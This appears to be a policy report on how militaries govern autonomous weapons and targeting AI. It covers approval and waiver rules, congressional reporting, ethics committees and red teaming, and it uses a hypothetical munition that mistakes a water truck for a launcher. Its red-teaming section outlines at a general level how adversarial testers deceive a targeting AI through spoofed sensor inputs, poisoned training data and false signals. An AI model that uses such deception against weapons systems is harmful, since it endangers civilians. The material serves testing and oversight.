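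The department's leaders have been pressing for speed. In a January 2026 memo on AI strategy, cited by Basumallik and colleagues, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment. In November, Hegseth reissued guidance meant to shorten the long approval process for buying and fielding weapons that shoot down drones, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). Many of these weapons would be exempt from senior review if they defend a base under supervision, so they could be bought faster without a waiver.

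### What a signature does to responsibility

An official who signs an approval accepts a duty to have checked the items in the table, and the signature is evidence of that. How much blame the official bears depends on what the official knew. Suppose the test report disclosed that the range had no water trucks, and the official signed without asking about them. The official then shares the blame if that omission led to the strike. If the tester hid the omission, most of the blame moves to the tester. Investigators would therefore need the papers the official had when signing, as well as the signature.

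A commander remains responsible after a weapon is approved. The directive requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates one of these weapons to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. The heads of the combatant commands, who run US military operations, must also keep to the uses for which a weapon was designed, tested and approved. The water-truck commander could therefore cite the approval as a reason for trusting the munition in the conditions it covered, but it would count against a commander who sent the munition somewhere the testers had never considered.

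Requiring three signatures makes it harder for one enthusiast to push a bad weapon through, but it also recreates the problem of many hands. The policy chief may rely on the acquisition chief to understand the tests, while the acquisition chief relies on the vice chairman to know how troops will use the weapon. The problem grows because the officials change between the two stages. The research chief approves a design with a 15-second window but has no part in the decision to field it. The acquisition chief joins that decision when changing the window would be expensive. Either could have objected, and an inquiry should ask both why they did not.

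The directive has no penalties for an official who signs carelessly. The president or the secretary of defense could dismiss that official, but they may have wanted the weapon quickly. Kun's definition requires a forum that can impose a sanction, and Congress is a more promising candidate because it controls the department's money and can summon its officials.

### What the Pentagon must tell Congress

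Basumallik and colleagues describe how Congress has used the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defence policy, to demand more information about the directive each year. The fiscal 2024 act requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain why it was made. The fiscal 2025 act requires annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including any that received a waiver.

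The president signed the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026 on 18 December 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. Section 1061 gives the Pentagon 30 days after issuing a waiver to notify the committees in writing. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and estimate how long the waiver will last. It must be unclassified but may include a classified annex.

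These duties make it harder to exempt a weapon quietly, and lawmakers who know about a waiver can hold a hearing or cut the programme's funds. A waiver does not require their consent, however, and troops could use a weapon for nearly a month before the committees learned that its review was unfinished. Basumallik and colleagues also see a gap in section 1061, which does not require the Pentagon to report again if a waiver runs past its estimated end. They suggest requiring notice of extensions and regular updates on open-ended waivers, since the annual reports might not mention waivers from earlier years.

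None of this covers most decision-support systems. Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 act partly fills that gap by ordering a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models the department uses. The team has until June 2027 to finish the framework and until January 2028 to assess the major systems. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. As Basumallik and colleagues observe, some of the most powerful systems might have few users, and a targeting tool for a small planning cell could fall below that threshold.

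### The order to update the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered Hegseth in a national security memorandum to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it annually after that. The stated purpose was to keep pace with AI and ensure the adoption of systems that respect the chain of command. The directive had been publicly debated a few months earlier, during the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over contract terms.

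The 90 days ran out on 3 September. No published update appears in news coverage from the following months, and the 2023 revision remains the latest public version. The Pentagon may have issued an update without announcing it. If so, the fiscal 2024 act would require it to brief the defence committees, so lawmakers could know about changes that the public does not.

An update could strengthen or weaken senior review, since the department wrote the policy and the order left most of the content to Hegseth. That discretion is the main argument for putting the rules into law, because a statute would set a minimum that no secretary could remove alone. The argument against is that Congress may lock in rules that stop making sense as the technology changes. Basumallik and colleagues suggest as a compromise that Congress let any detailed rules expire after a year or two unless it renews them.

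### Senator Kelly's bill

Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona, has proposed a much more detailed set of rules in the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026). The bill is not law. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that in June Kelly also added a provision on human authority over lethal force to the Senate's draft of the annual defence act.

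Its title refers to a commander's or operator's ability to understand the conditions in which a weapon works, supervise or stop its use of force, and ensure that it complies with the law. The secretary of defense would have to ensure that autonomous weapons and other military AI support this ability. Designers would have to give operators enough information to understand what the weapon is doing, and a way to take manual control if an enemy jams or deceives it. These design rules apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and several also apply only "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer could use the second phrase to argue that a weapon that acts too fast for human supervision does not have to allow it.

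The bill's firmest requirement is that the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon's chief weapons tester, certify any autonomous weapon capable of attacking without human supervision before the Pentagon fields it. The director would have to certify that the weapon allows for ultimate human responsibility and has passed tests of its security, safety and reliability, "including retesting following any significant software update or change in operational environment". Within 18 months of the bill becoming law, the director would also have to publish testing standards, unclassified as far as possible.

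This would give a decisive role to an official whose main job is testing. Under the directive, the director sets standards and evaluates tests, but the three senior officials make the decision. The director would be better able than they are to notice a weak test, though recent cuts to the office could limit how many weapons its staff can examine. The bill also has no waiver for urgent need, so the certification rule would be much harder to bypass than senior review.

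Each certification would have to include an assessment by an independent red team, which would try to manipulate the weapon under realistic conditions, including jamming, false signals and lost communications. The team might discover that an enemy could make a truck look like a launcher. It would be less likely to discover that the software mistakes trucks for launchers when nobody is trying to fool it, which is the kind of error ordinary testing is meant to find.

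Other parts of the bill apply after a weapon is fielded. Weapons would have to record target selection, the logic behind decisions and the operator's actions in enough detail to review an attack afterwards. The Pentagon would also have to set up a central repository of incidents, modelled on the systems airlines and pilots use to report safety problems. It would include near misses, and cases in which a system selected a target contrary to the commander's intent, even if no attack followed. If the munition had marked three other water trucks as launchers that week and an operator had aborted each time, the repository would include those incidents.

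The bill would give operators a way to raise concerns about a weapon's reliability or its controls "without fear of reprisal". This matters because operators see many of the errors first and depend on their commanders for promotion. It would also be much harder to blame an operator for the strike if superiors had ignored the operator's complaint that 15 seconds was too short. The bill would also require tests of how well operators identify targets manually, and retraining whenever software changes.

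Congress would receive a report on autonomous weapons within a year and then every six months for several years, and classified briefings on incidents twice a year. The bill would also create an office within the department to prevent civilian harm and coordinate the response to it. The bill sets no penalty for breaking its rules, so punishing a careless official would still depend on existing law and the official's superiors.

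On 8 June, Senator Adam Schiff introduced a separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026). It would set design and safety requirements for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so it would cover weapons that are exempt from senior review.

### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

The House and Senate armed services committees both included rules on autonomous weapons in their drafts of the fiscal 2027 NDAA. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes the two drafts as in many ways an attempt by lawmakers to check the Pentagon's power over policy, after a year of disputes that included the war in Iran.

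The House draft would have given the Pentagon a year to update its policy, compared with the 90 days in the president's order, but it was more specific about what the policy had to include. It would have required procedures for identifying the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending a use of force. This comes close to the assignment of duties called for in the responsibility-gap debate. In the water-truck case, investigators would at least start with a list of the people directly involved in the strike, but the list would not include whoever approved the update.

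The House draft would also have extended the directive to AI that recommends targets or helps plan operations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine this would be a "big change". He reasoned that planning by a large staff has built-in checks, because specialists in different fields question each other's choices, whereas it is almost impossible to see how an AI system reached its plan. William Bender, a retired Air Force general, supported oversight but worried that Congress would be slow to loosen restrictions as the systems improved.

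The Senate draft went further on weapons. Basumallik and colleagues describe it as a detailed system of governance with a more definite minimum standard. The draft kept the directive's phrase about appropriate levels of human judgement but did not directly address waivers, so it was unclear whether the deputy secretary could still grant them. That omission could have mattered more than the standard, because a waiver might have excused a weapon from meeting it.

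Negotiators then merged the two versions, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the result on 8 December. The opening titles of the corresponding House text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), cover procurement and research. Their section headings include standards for autonomous defences against small drones, autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships, and DOT&E's deputy directors and annual reports. None of these headings mentions a general approval rule for autonomous weapons or the Kelly bill's certification. The negotiators may not have dropped those rules, because Congress tends to put them in later titles, as it did with section 1061 the year before, but it is too early to assume that either committee's proposal survived. The merged text was still a bill on 8 December.

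### Whether the approval covered the updated software

If the water-truck munition were American, its approval would probably still have been formally in force on the day of the strike, although the evidence behind it concerned different software. An approval does not lapse automatically after a software update. Under the 2023 revision, changes to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment can require a new senior review, but only if they are substantial. The developer might well have avoided that review by describing the update as a routine improvement in recognition.

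The duty to retest is much stricter. Under the 2012 text, any change after the first operational tests must go through further testing, carried out by the armed service that owns the weapon. That service should therefore have retested the munition during the twelve days between the update and the strike. If it did not, the service and whoever ran the munition's programme are responsible for the failure, which the operator had no way of knowing about.

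Retesting might still have missed the problem. The 2012 text calls for a regression test, in which engineers repeat earlier tests to confirm that critical safety features still work. Engineers must also look for new operating states and for changes in how the weapon moves between states, for example from searching to attacking. This suits software made of explicit rules. An update to a neural network may change only the scores it produces. The munition would have the same states and would still move from searching to attacking when a score passed 0.85. A regression test would catch the error if the engineers counted the correct labelling of civilian vehicles as a critical safety feature and kept pictures of water trucks to test it on.

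The Kelly bill seems to fit this case because it requires retesting after a significant update, but its certification rule covers weapons capable of attacking without human supervision. The Pentagon could argue that the rule did not apply to this munition because an operator could abort the attack. A critic could reply that a munition that strikes unless someone stops it within 15 seconds is plainly capable of attacking unsupervised. The bill also does not define "significant", so the most useful document for an investigator may be the record classifying the update as minor, if one exists.

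## Ethics committees in defence ministries and companies

People conducting a legal or senior review of a weapon do not have to consider whether using it would be right. A munition that gives its operator 15 seconds to catch a mistake might be legal and pass its tests, but a force might still have good reason to refuse it. Several defence ministries and companies have set up ethics committees to consider such questions.

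An ethics committee is a standing group that advises on, or decides, whether systems or policies are ethically acceptable. Its influence depends mostly on its powers. Some committees only write principles, for example that people must be able to switch a system off. Some advise on particular systems, so officials at least hear objections before they go ahead. A few can stop a project until they approve it. In defence, most committees write principles or comment on policy.

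### The comparison with medicine

The committees that review medical research are much stronger. The US Congress required them in 1974, two years after journalists revealed that the Public Health Service had spent decades studying syphilis in hundreds of Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, while leaving them untreated. Federal rules require each committee to have at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one with no other tie to the institution. Members with a conflict of interest in a study cannot take part in reviewing it.

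A board can demand changes to a study, reject it, or suspend it if participants suffer unexpected serious harm. A hospital's director may cancel a study the board approved but may not authorise one it rejected. Researchers need the board's consent before they change an approved study, unless the change removes an immediate danger to participants.

Much of this could apply to weapons. A committee could include outsiders with security clearances and review a written plan and any changes to it. A rule like the one on changes to studies would have required the committee's consent before the update in the water-truck case. The committee could also have asked for an experiment showing that operators can tell a tanker from a launcher in 15 seconds.

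Unlike people in a drug trial, a water truck driver endangered by a weapon has not agreed to the risk and cannot withdraw. That seems a reason for stricter review, since the driver cannot protect himself by refusing. Armed forces object that outsiders may not be allowed to see how a weapon works, and that wartime decisions cannot wait for a committee's next meeting. Security clearances can deal with much of the first problem. The second is harder to solve, although it hardly applies to a munition that a ministry spends years developing.

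The law already treats research and combat differently. US research rules exclude authorised operational activities in support of defence missions. In Britain, a Ministry of Defence research ethics committee reviews the ministry's studies with human participants. The committee would normally have to approve an experiment to measure how fast British operators can abort an attack, but it would not have to approve an actual attack.

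### The Pentagon's principles and the offices that applied them

In October 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, a group of technology executives and academics that advised the US secretary of defense, published five principles for military AI. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the board. It wanted the department's AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" meant, among other things, that engineers could audit how a system was built and worked. "Governable" meant that a system could avoid unintended harm, and that people or software could switch it off if it misbehaved.

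The board could only make recommendations, and Defense Secretary Mark Esper changed some of the wording when he adopted its principles in February 2020. For example, the board had asked the department to take steps to avoid unintended bias that would harm people, but Esper promised steps to minimise it. Still, the board wrote most of a policy that the whole department was supposed to follow, which is more influence than most ethics committees have.

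The Pentagon has repeatedly reorganised the work of turning the principles into instructions for engineers and testers. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, traces the history. The first office in charge, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, closed in 2022. Its successor, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), took on a plan with 64 tasks for putting the principles into practice. In August 2025 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the CDAO under the research and engineering chief, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). Until then it had reported directly to the deputy secretary.

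Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that the auditors found that 29 of the 64 tasks remained unfinished in April 2026. In February, the office had filled three of its ten posts for responsible AI. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told the auditors that other priorities, such as guidance on generative AI, had kept staff from organising meetings.

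GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. In four cases, respondents said that none of their project's requirements matched the department's responsible-AI tenets, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). In three, they were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs. Ten projects are a small sample of the 378 that the department had reported by February, and a project without requirements that match the tenets may still be safe. But testers have little reason to check whether a system is traceable if its requirements don't include traceability.

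The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy also changed the meaning of "responsible AI" to include using models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The department now treats a developer's ban on certain targeting uses as an obstacle to responsible AI, though the developer might see it as an ethical safeguard.

In autumn 2026 the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) found that the office's redesigned website named only two officials. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was running the Maven programme. Early in 2026 the Pentagon had also merged the Defense Innovation Board with the older Defense Science Board. The principles have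 outlasted both the board that wrote them and the office that first applied them, but outsiders now find it harder to learn who is in charge of applying them.

### Britain's advisory panel

Britain's AI Ethics Advisory Panel looks more like a traditional ethics committee, with ethicists and a disarmament campaigner among its members. Under its terms of reference (Ministry of Defence, 2020), it advises on principles, policies and frameworks but cannot make decisions. The ministry's top civil servant was to chair it, invite the members and rule on their conflicts of interest. Outside members would spend about two hours a quarter on panel work and could receive their papers as little as 48 hours before a meeting.

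The ministry was secretive about the panel at first. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2021) record that it told members they should be a source of "honest and open advice" but had not yet decided when to disclose that the panel existed. The terms of reference ruled out publishing minutes and barred outside members from revealing details of the discussions. The campaign group Drone Wars UK obtained the panel's papers through a freedom of information request. Its *Military AI* (2023) reported that independent members had repeatedly pressed for more openness.

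One member also doubted that the panel was achieving much. She told a House of Lords committee that the panel had so far only received drafts and given feedback, according to Drone Wars UK's *MoD’s AI ethics panel expert tells Lord’s Committee* (2023). Meetings lasted an hour and a half, and she said the experts "did not even scratch the surface" of many issues.

In December 2023 the Lords committee concluded that the government had not yet been as transparent as it claimed to be. It called on the ministry to publish the panel's terms, membership, agendas and minutes, along with a yearly transparency report. It also wanted the panel to examine how ethical principles work in armed conflict, and to cover AI in autonomous weapons. At the panel's next meeting, members said the attention to transparency was helpful, according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes*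 (2024).

The Ministry of Defence's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) accepted that there was more to do and promised to publish the minutes. It described the panel as instrumental in developing the ministry's ethical principles. It answered the call for a wider remit by saying that the existing terms already covered autonomous weapons. Those terms covered policy on the weapons, but the Lords had also asked about practice in war. To judge that, the panel would need to see particular military uses, and the ministry was still considering whether independent experts could examine sensitive ones.

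The ministry kept its promise to publish the panel's minutes. At the tenth meeting, in February 2025, the chair said that publication would continue routinely, according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 19 February 2025* (2025). The panel did not meet again until December. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) for that eleventh meeting show that the chief scientific adviser chaired in place of the director general for transformation. The ministry was being reorganised and had not yet confirmed who would chair the panel in future. Attendees included an executive from the arms company BAE Systems and the head of Article 36, a campaign group named after the treaty provision on legal reviews. Members asked to meet more often. If all eleven meetings lasted 90 minutes, the panel had met for 16.5 hours in nearly five years.

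Some of the advice was good. Alex Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute told the December meeting that a false output from a decision-support system causes harm only if someone believes it and acts on it. He wanted safeguards to focus on whether users can challenge or disregard the output. Members also said that designers must give people ways to disagree with the machine's output. An engineer designing the water-truck operator's display could have used that advice, although the panel was discussing AI in general rather than any particular display.

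It is unclear whether the panel still exists. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* (2026) reported that the Ministry of Defence had replaced it with an "AI Expert Advisory Group". In August 2026 a ministry web page still described the panel as active, though the page may have been out of date. If the new group has taken over, its terms of reference will matter more than the absence of "ethics" from its name. The ministry took about three years to publish the old panel's terms of reference.

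### France's committee and its opinion on lethal autonomy

France's defence ethics committee has directly addressed autonomous weapons. Florence Parly, then the armed forces minister, set it up in January 2020 as a permanent body of 18 military and civilian members. It advises the minister, who is free to reject its opinions.

In an April 2021 opinion, the committee distinguished fully autonomous lethal weapons from lethal weapons with some autonomous functions. It counted a weapon as fully autonomous if it could change its own rules for attacking targets and act without commanders assessing the situation. It advised France to renounce fully autonomous weapons but to continue research on how to defend against them. It found partly autonomous weapons acceptable under conditions concerning command, risk control, legal compliance, and users' competence and confidence in the system.

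The advice on fully autonomous weapons required little of the ministry, because Parly had already said in 2019 that France would not build them. The committee also defines these weapons very narrowly. It would probably have called the water-truck munition only partly autonomous, because the munition applies a threshold that someone else set.

The conditions for partly autonomous weapons are therefore the more useful part of the opinion. A French official who took them seriously would have to ask whether 15 seconds gave the operator real control over the risk, and whether the operator's training still matched the software after the update. The committee could not check the answers because it does not approve weapons.

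### NATO's review board and the European Defence Fund

NATO's defence ministers created the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board in October 2022. Its members are national experts, and its first major task was to develop a certification standard for responsible AI, which NATO wanted by the end of 2023. The British government's reply to the House of Lords, published in February 2024, still described the standard as under development.

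A standard could affect more weapons than an occasional opinion, because a ministry can write it into a contract and refuse to pay a supplier who does not meet it. However, NATO's members decide what to buy and how to approve it without needing the board's permission. NATO itself also buys AI, and it did not need the board's consent to buy a version of the Maven Smart System in 2025.

The European Union has one of the few ethics checks in defence that can stop a project, although only by refusing it money. The European Defence Fund, which has about €8 billion for military research and development from 2021 to 2027, requires companies that apply to assess the ethical issues in their own proposals. The European Commission then screens the proposals, with help from independent experts in serious cases, and must reject any that are not ethically acceptable. It can also carry out ethics checks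 during a project.

The fund's rules also exclude lethal autonomous weapons that do not allow for meaningful human control over decisions to strike people. The makers of the water-truck munition could try to get around that exclusion by pointing to the abort control, or by arguing that the munition attacks launchers and not people, even though launchers have crews. If the experts rejected both arguments, a member state could still pay for the munition from its own budget, and the fund's screeners would have no further say.

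These rules still apply in 2026 and cover the fund's budget through 2027. The screening comes early enough to change a design cheaply, but the EU grant may have ended years before a force installs an update on the finished weapon.

### Company boards

A developer could set up its own committee and give it any powers it liked. In one of two well-known attempts that ended badly, Google announced an eight-member external advisory council on 26 March 2019 to consider hard questions about its AI, then dissolved it nine days later. More than 2,000 employees had signed a petition against one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigrants. The choice of another member, who ran a drone company, also drew criticism. The council never gave any advice, so its failure mainly shows how hard it is to choose members whom both a company's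 managers and its staff will trust.

Google had published its own AI principles the year before, including a promise not to design AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025 and needed no outside committee's consent to do so.

Axon's board lasted longer and had some influence. Axon sells Tasers and body cameras to police forces, so this is a policing case, but it is a rare public example of a company overriding its ethics board on an armed robot. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to. In May 2022 a majority of the board voted against even a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones to stop school shootings.

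Axon's ethics board objected publicly, and the company paused the project within days. Nine members, most of the board, resigned anyway. The board had no veto, and Axon had shown that it would announce a product the board opposed. But the objection drew wide attention and probably helped bring about the pause. Axon later set up a new advisory council.

Members of a military committee would find it harder to do the same. The Axon members could tell reporters what they objected to because the company had announced its plan. Under the British panel's terms of reference, an outside member who resigned over a weapon could not describe the discussion that led to the resignation, so the public would learn only that the member had left.

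### The AI Futures Steering Committee

In section 1535 of the fiscal 2026 defence act, Congress required the secretary of defense to establish an AI Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces the section in full. The committee's main subject is AI more capable than any that now exists, including systems that approach artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. The committee must also write a strategy for governing advanced AI, which has to include ethical guardrails to keep "appropriate human decision making" as far as practical and assess how well people could override such systems.

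The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs co-chair the committee. The other members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services, the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and finance, and the department's chief AI officer. Unlike a panel of philosophers, people of this rank can change what the department buys.

They are also largely the people whose decisions an ethics committee would question. The vice chairman approves autonomous weapons in senior review, and the deputy secretary can waive most of that review. The law does not reserve a seat for an ethicist, a lawyer, the chief weapons tester or anyone from outside government. It also does not name the under secretary for policy, who approves autonomous weapons at both stages of senior review. The secretary may add representatives from other parts of the department, which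 could close these gaps.

The law requires the committee to meet at least once every three months but provides no dedicated staff or budget. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the committee might meet only three or four times before its report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027. They worry that busy members will send subordinates, who may produce a report that satisfies Congress while putting off the hard disagreements. They also think the committee could push the department to prepare for advanced AI if its chairs put real effort into it.

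As of 30 June 2026, no public document showed whether the committee existed. The law did not require the Pentagon to announce it, so the lack of a document is only weak evidence that it did not exist. Senator Jim Banks wrote to Hegseth in March asking for a briefing on plans for the committee. The Pentagon must publish the unclassified part of the January report, which should give outsiders their first good information about the work. The committee's mandate expires at the end of 2027.

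### Ethics washing

Critics call it "ethics washing" when an institution uses an ethics committee to look responsible without changing what it does. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made this charge in 2019 about a European Commission expert group on which he had served. He had helped draft a list of AI uses that Europe should never permit, including lethal autonomous weapons. According to Metzinger, other members had the term "red lines" removed, and the final guidelines listed only "critical concerns". He thought the industry was using the ethics debate to delay binding law.

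The charge fits some of what happened in Britain. The ministry could point to a panel of independent experts while keeping the panel's discussions secret and showing it mostly drafts. At the December 2025 meeting, members themselves recommended presenting ethics as an "enabler" of faster progress and paying attention to the ethical risks of not using AI. The argument for this is serious, since a force that refuses a more accurate weapon may kill more civilians with the old one. But a committee that expects to help with AI adoption may find it awkward to recommend stopping.

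Defenders of advisory committees reply that advice has most of its effect early, out of public view. Requiring a 60-second abort window, or a display that shows the image before the score, costs little before engineers have designed a munition but may be unaffordable once the factory has built a thousand. On this view, an adviser who adds one sentence to a requirement may protect more people than a board that rejects a finished weapon, and counting vetoes misses most of what committees achieve.

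This is plausible, but it is hard to check without knowing what the institution planned before the advice and what it did afterwards. Axon passes that test for face recognition, and Esper's adoption of the Pentagon principles passes it for policy, though the GAO survey suggests that the principles often did not reach individual projects. The British government credited its panel with shaping principles and commenting on case studies, but in its reply to the Lords it named no system that the ministry had changed or dropped as a result. A ministry could answer the charge by publishing its panel's main recommendations each year, with its response to each.

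### Whether anyone could have asked them about the water truck

An official could have asked the British panel or the French committee whether a 15-second abort window is ever acceptable, but didn't have to. Either could have given a useful answer, and the question is general enough to discuss without revealing secrets. The Steering Committee would probably have considered a munition with ordinary recognition software too simple for its remit. EU screeners would have seen the proposal only if the developer had applied for EU money, and a company board would have seen the design only if the developer had such a board and chose to consult it.

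The update is harder for all of these committees to deal with. It went out twelve days before the strike, and the British panel once went almost ten months between meetings. Even a committee that met every week would have needed someone to tell it that the new version labelled vehicles differently, and perhaps nobody knew that it did.

None of these bodies is a forum in Kun's sense. After the strike, they could not have required the developer, the commander or the officials to explain themselves, and the driver's family had no right to complain to them. Medical researchers must promptly report unexpected harm to participants, so a medical board would at least have heard about the death and could have suspended the study.

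A defence ministry could give a committee a narrow version of that power. An update that changes how a munition labels vehicles could not enter service until a few members with security clearance had seen the test results, and they would have to meet within days of a request. Members would also take on some responsibility, so if they had let this update through without asking whether anyone had tested it on water trucks, they would share the blame for the strike.

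## Red teams and adversarial testing

An ethics committee could ask whether an operator can tell a water truck from a missile launcher in 15 seconds. A red team could test this by playing the enemy, trying to mislead operators at the screen and counting how many misidentify the vehicle.

### Four practices that people confuse

Armed forces use the term "red team" for three kinds of work, and outsiders often confuse all of them with operational testing.

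Some red teams challenge plans by playing the enemy in a war game or arguing against a proposed operation. They look for bad assumptions more than for faulty software. Such a team might point out that an enemy that had heard of the water-truck munition would keep its launchers close to civilian traffic.

Cyber red teams try to break into computer systems. One might check whether an intruder could tamper with the munition's updates. The US standards agency NIST defines a red team in this sense as people authorised to imitate a potential adversary's attack on an organisation's security. The definition appears in *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency.

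AI red teams try to make a model produce wrong or harmful outputs. They test chatbots mostly by writing prompts, but they might test a munition by interfering with its sensor inputs or its software's training data.

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that cyber and AI red teams should merge, because a real attacker will use whichever weak point is easiest. It draws on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cyber red teams. None of the cyber papers described a team exploiting an AI component. All of the AI papers did, but none reported agreeing the terms of the exercise or scanning the whole system for weaknesses, as cyber teams do.

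Operational testers measure how well a weapon works in realistic use, so they need a fair sample of conditions and they report a rate. A red team instead looks for the worst case and reports an example. Red teams can also support operational tests. Under the fiscal 2026 defense act, the defense secretary must give Congress a certification before eliminating some of the red teams that do this, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

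An official who hears that a weapon has "passed red teaming" should ask what kind of red teaming was done. A cyber team could spend a month failing to break into the weapon's network without testing whether its software mistakes a water truck for a target.

### The Millennium Challenge war game

The most famous military red team took part in Millennium Challenge, a $250 million war game that US Joint Forces Command ran in the summer of 2002 to test ideas about fast, high-technology warfare. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) describes how a "blue" team of 350 people played the United States against a "red" team of 90, who played a country resembling Iraq or Iran. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led the red team. General Buck Kernan, who headed the command, said publicly that the red team could win.

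Van Riper expected the American blue team to attack, so he struck first with missiles and speedboats full of explosives. Within about ten minutes the blue team had lost 19 ships, including its aircraft carrier. Kernan ordered the referees to refloat them because real paratroopers and marines were waiting at bases across the United States to rehearse an invasion and were available for only 36 hours.

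The referees then told the red team to leave its air defences in the open and not to shoot at the aircraft carrying the invasion force. Van Riper recorded his complaints that August in a secret report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). From 29 July, he wrote, the exercise director bypassed him and gave orders to his chief of staff. A week later, the blue team could not gather enough forces to attack four islands, so the referees had the red team script a surrender on two of them. By then Van Riper had stepped down as red commander and become an adviser.

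Van Riper was a known sceptic of the ideas under test, so his account needs checking, and his own report contains some of the evidence for doing so. The referees accepted the loss of only four ships, a number he says they based on what the blue team needed to continue. It later emerged that the simulation had wrongly stopped the blue team's missiles from shooting down missiles fired from aircraft. A retired naval officer rechecked the results, removed every hit by an air-launched missile, and found that this would have saved only one ship.

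The command also conceded in its own final report, quoted by Zenko, that it had limited the red team's freedom until "the end state was scripted". Officials had by then told reporters that the exercise validated all 11 of its major concepts. The journalist who obtained Van Riper's report recounts in Jones's *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes* that the Pentagon took 11 years to release even a censored version. The official report, published in 2012, rated the loss of the carrier group "moderately unsuccessful".

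Restarting the game was defensible, since thousands of troops would otherwise have lost their training. But the command could have restarted it and still recorded the first battle as a defeat. Instead, officials used a victory they had arranged as evidence that their ideas worked. Some participants learned from the defeat anyway. B. B. Bell, the general who led the blue team, became an advocate of red teams and estimates that he later set up at least 20. But Anderson, who had been on the red team, and Dilegge write in *Six Rules for Wargaming* (2015) that the command's credibility never recovered.

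The host of an AI exercise can declare a successful attack unrealistic, and sometimes the host will be right. A military can limit abuse of this power by agreeing beforehand on what counts as a successful attack. It can also require the host to give a written reason for overruling a result and to keep the original result in the report, so that investigators will know who overruled it if the weapon later fails in the same way.

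### An exercise on a targeting system, step by step

Suppose a ministry hires a red team to examine the water-truck munition before approving it. The ministry and the team first agree on the scope in a document that cyber teams call rules of engagement. If the scope covers only the recognition software, nobody will test the operator's display or the way updates reach the munition. The agreement should also settle who receives the findings and when the team may publish them.

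The team next writes a threat model, which describes the enemy it will imitate, including that enemy's goals and resources. Sinha and colleagues criticise AI red teams for often skipping this step. The threat model could easily determine whether the team notices the problem with water trucks. A team imitating an enemy who wants to protect launchers will look for launchers the software misses. But an enemy might also want the munition to kill civilians and disgrace the force that sent it, and a team imitating that enemy will look for harmless vehicles that the software attacks.

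The ministry then decides how much access to give the team. DARPA is building an AI red team of this kind in its SABER programme, whose *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) lists four levels of access. White-box access lets the team examine the inside of the model, grey-box access gives it partial information, black-box access shows it only inputs and outputs, and hidden-box access gives it almost nothing. A team with more access finds more weaknesses in a given time, while a team with less gives a better idea of what an outsider could do. An enemy can recover munitions that fail to explode, so a ministry should not rely on its systems staying secret.

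The trials should start by measuring how often the software mislabels vehicles when nobody is interfering with it. Without this baseline, the ministry cannot tell how much of the damage the red team caused. Each SABER exercise lasts at least seven days on site, and participants need security clearances. The red team can learn from assessments of the system's performance, but it does not exchange information with the defending team. DARPA judges the red team by how much it disrupts the system and the decisions of the person supervising it.

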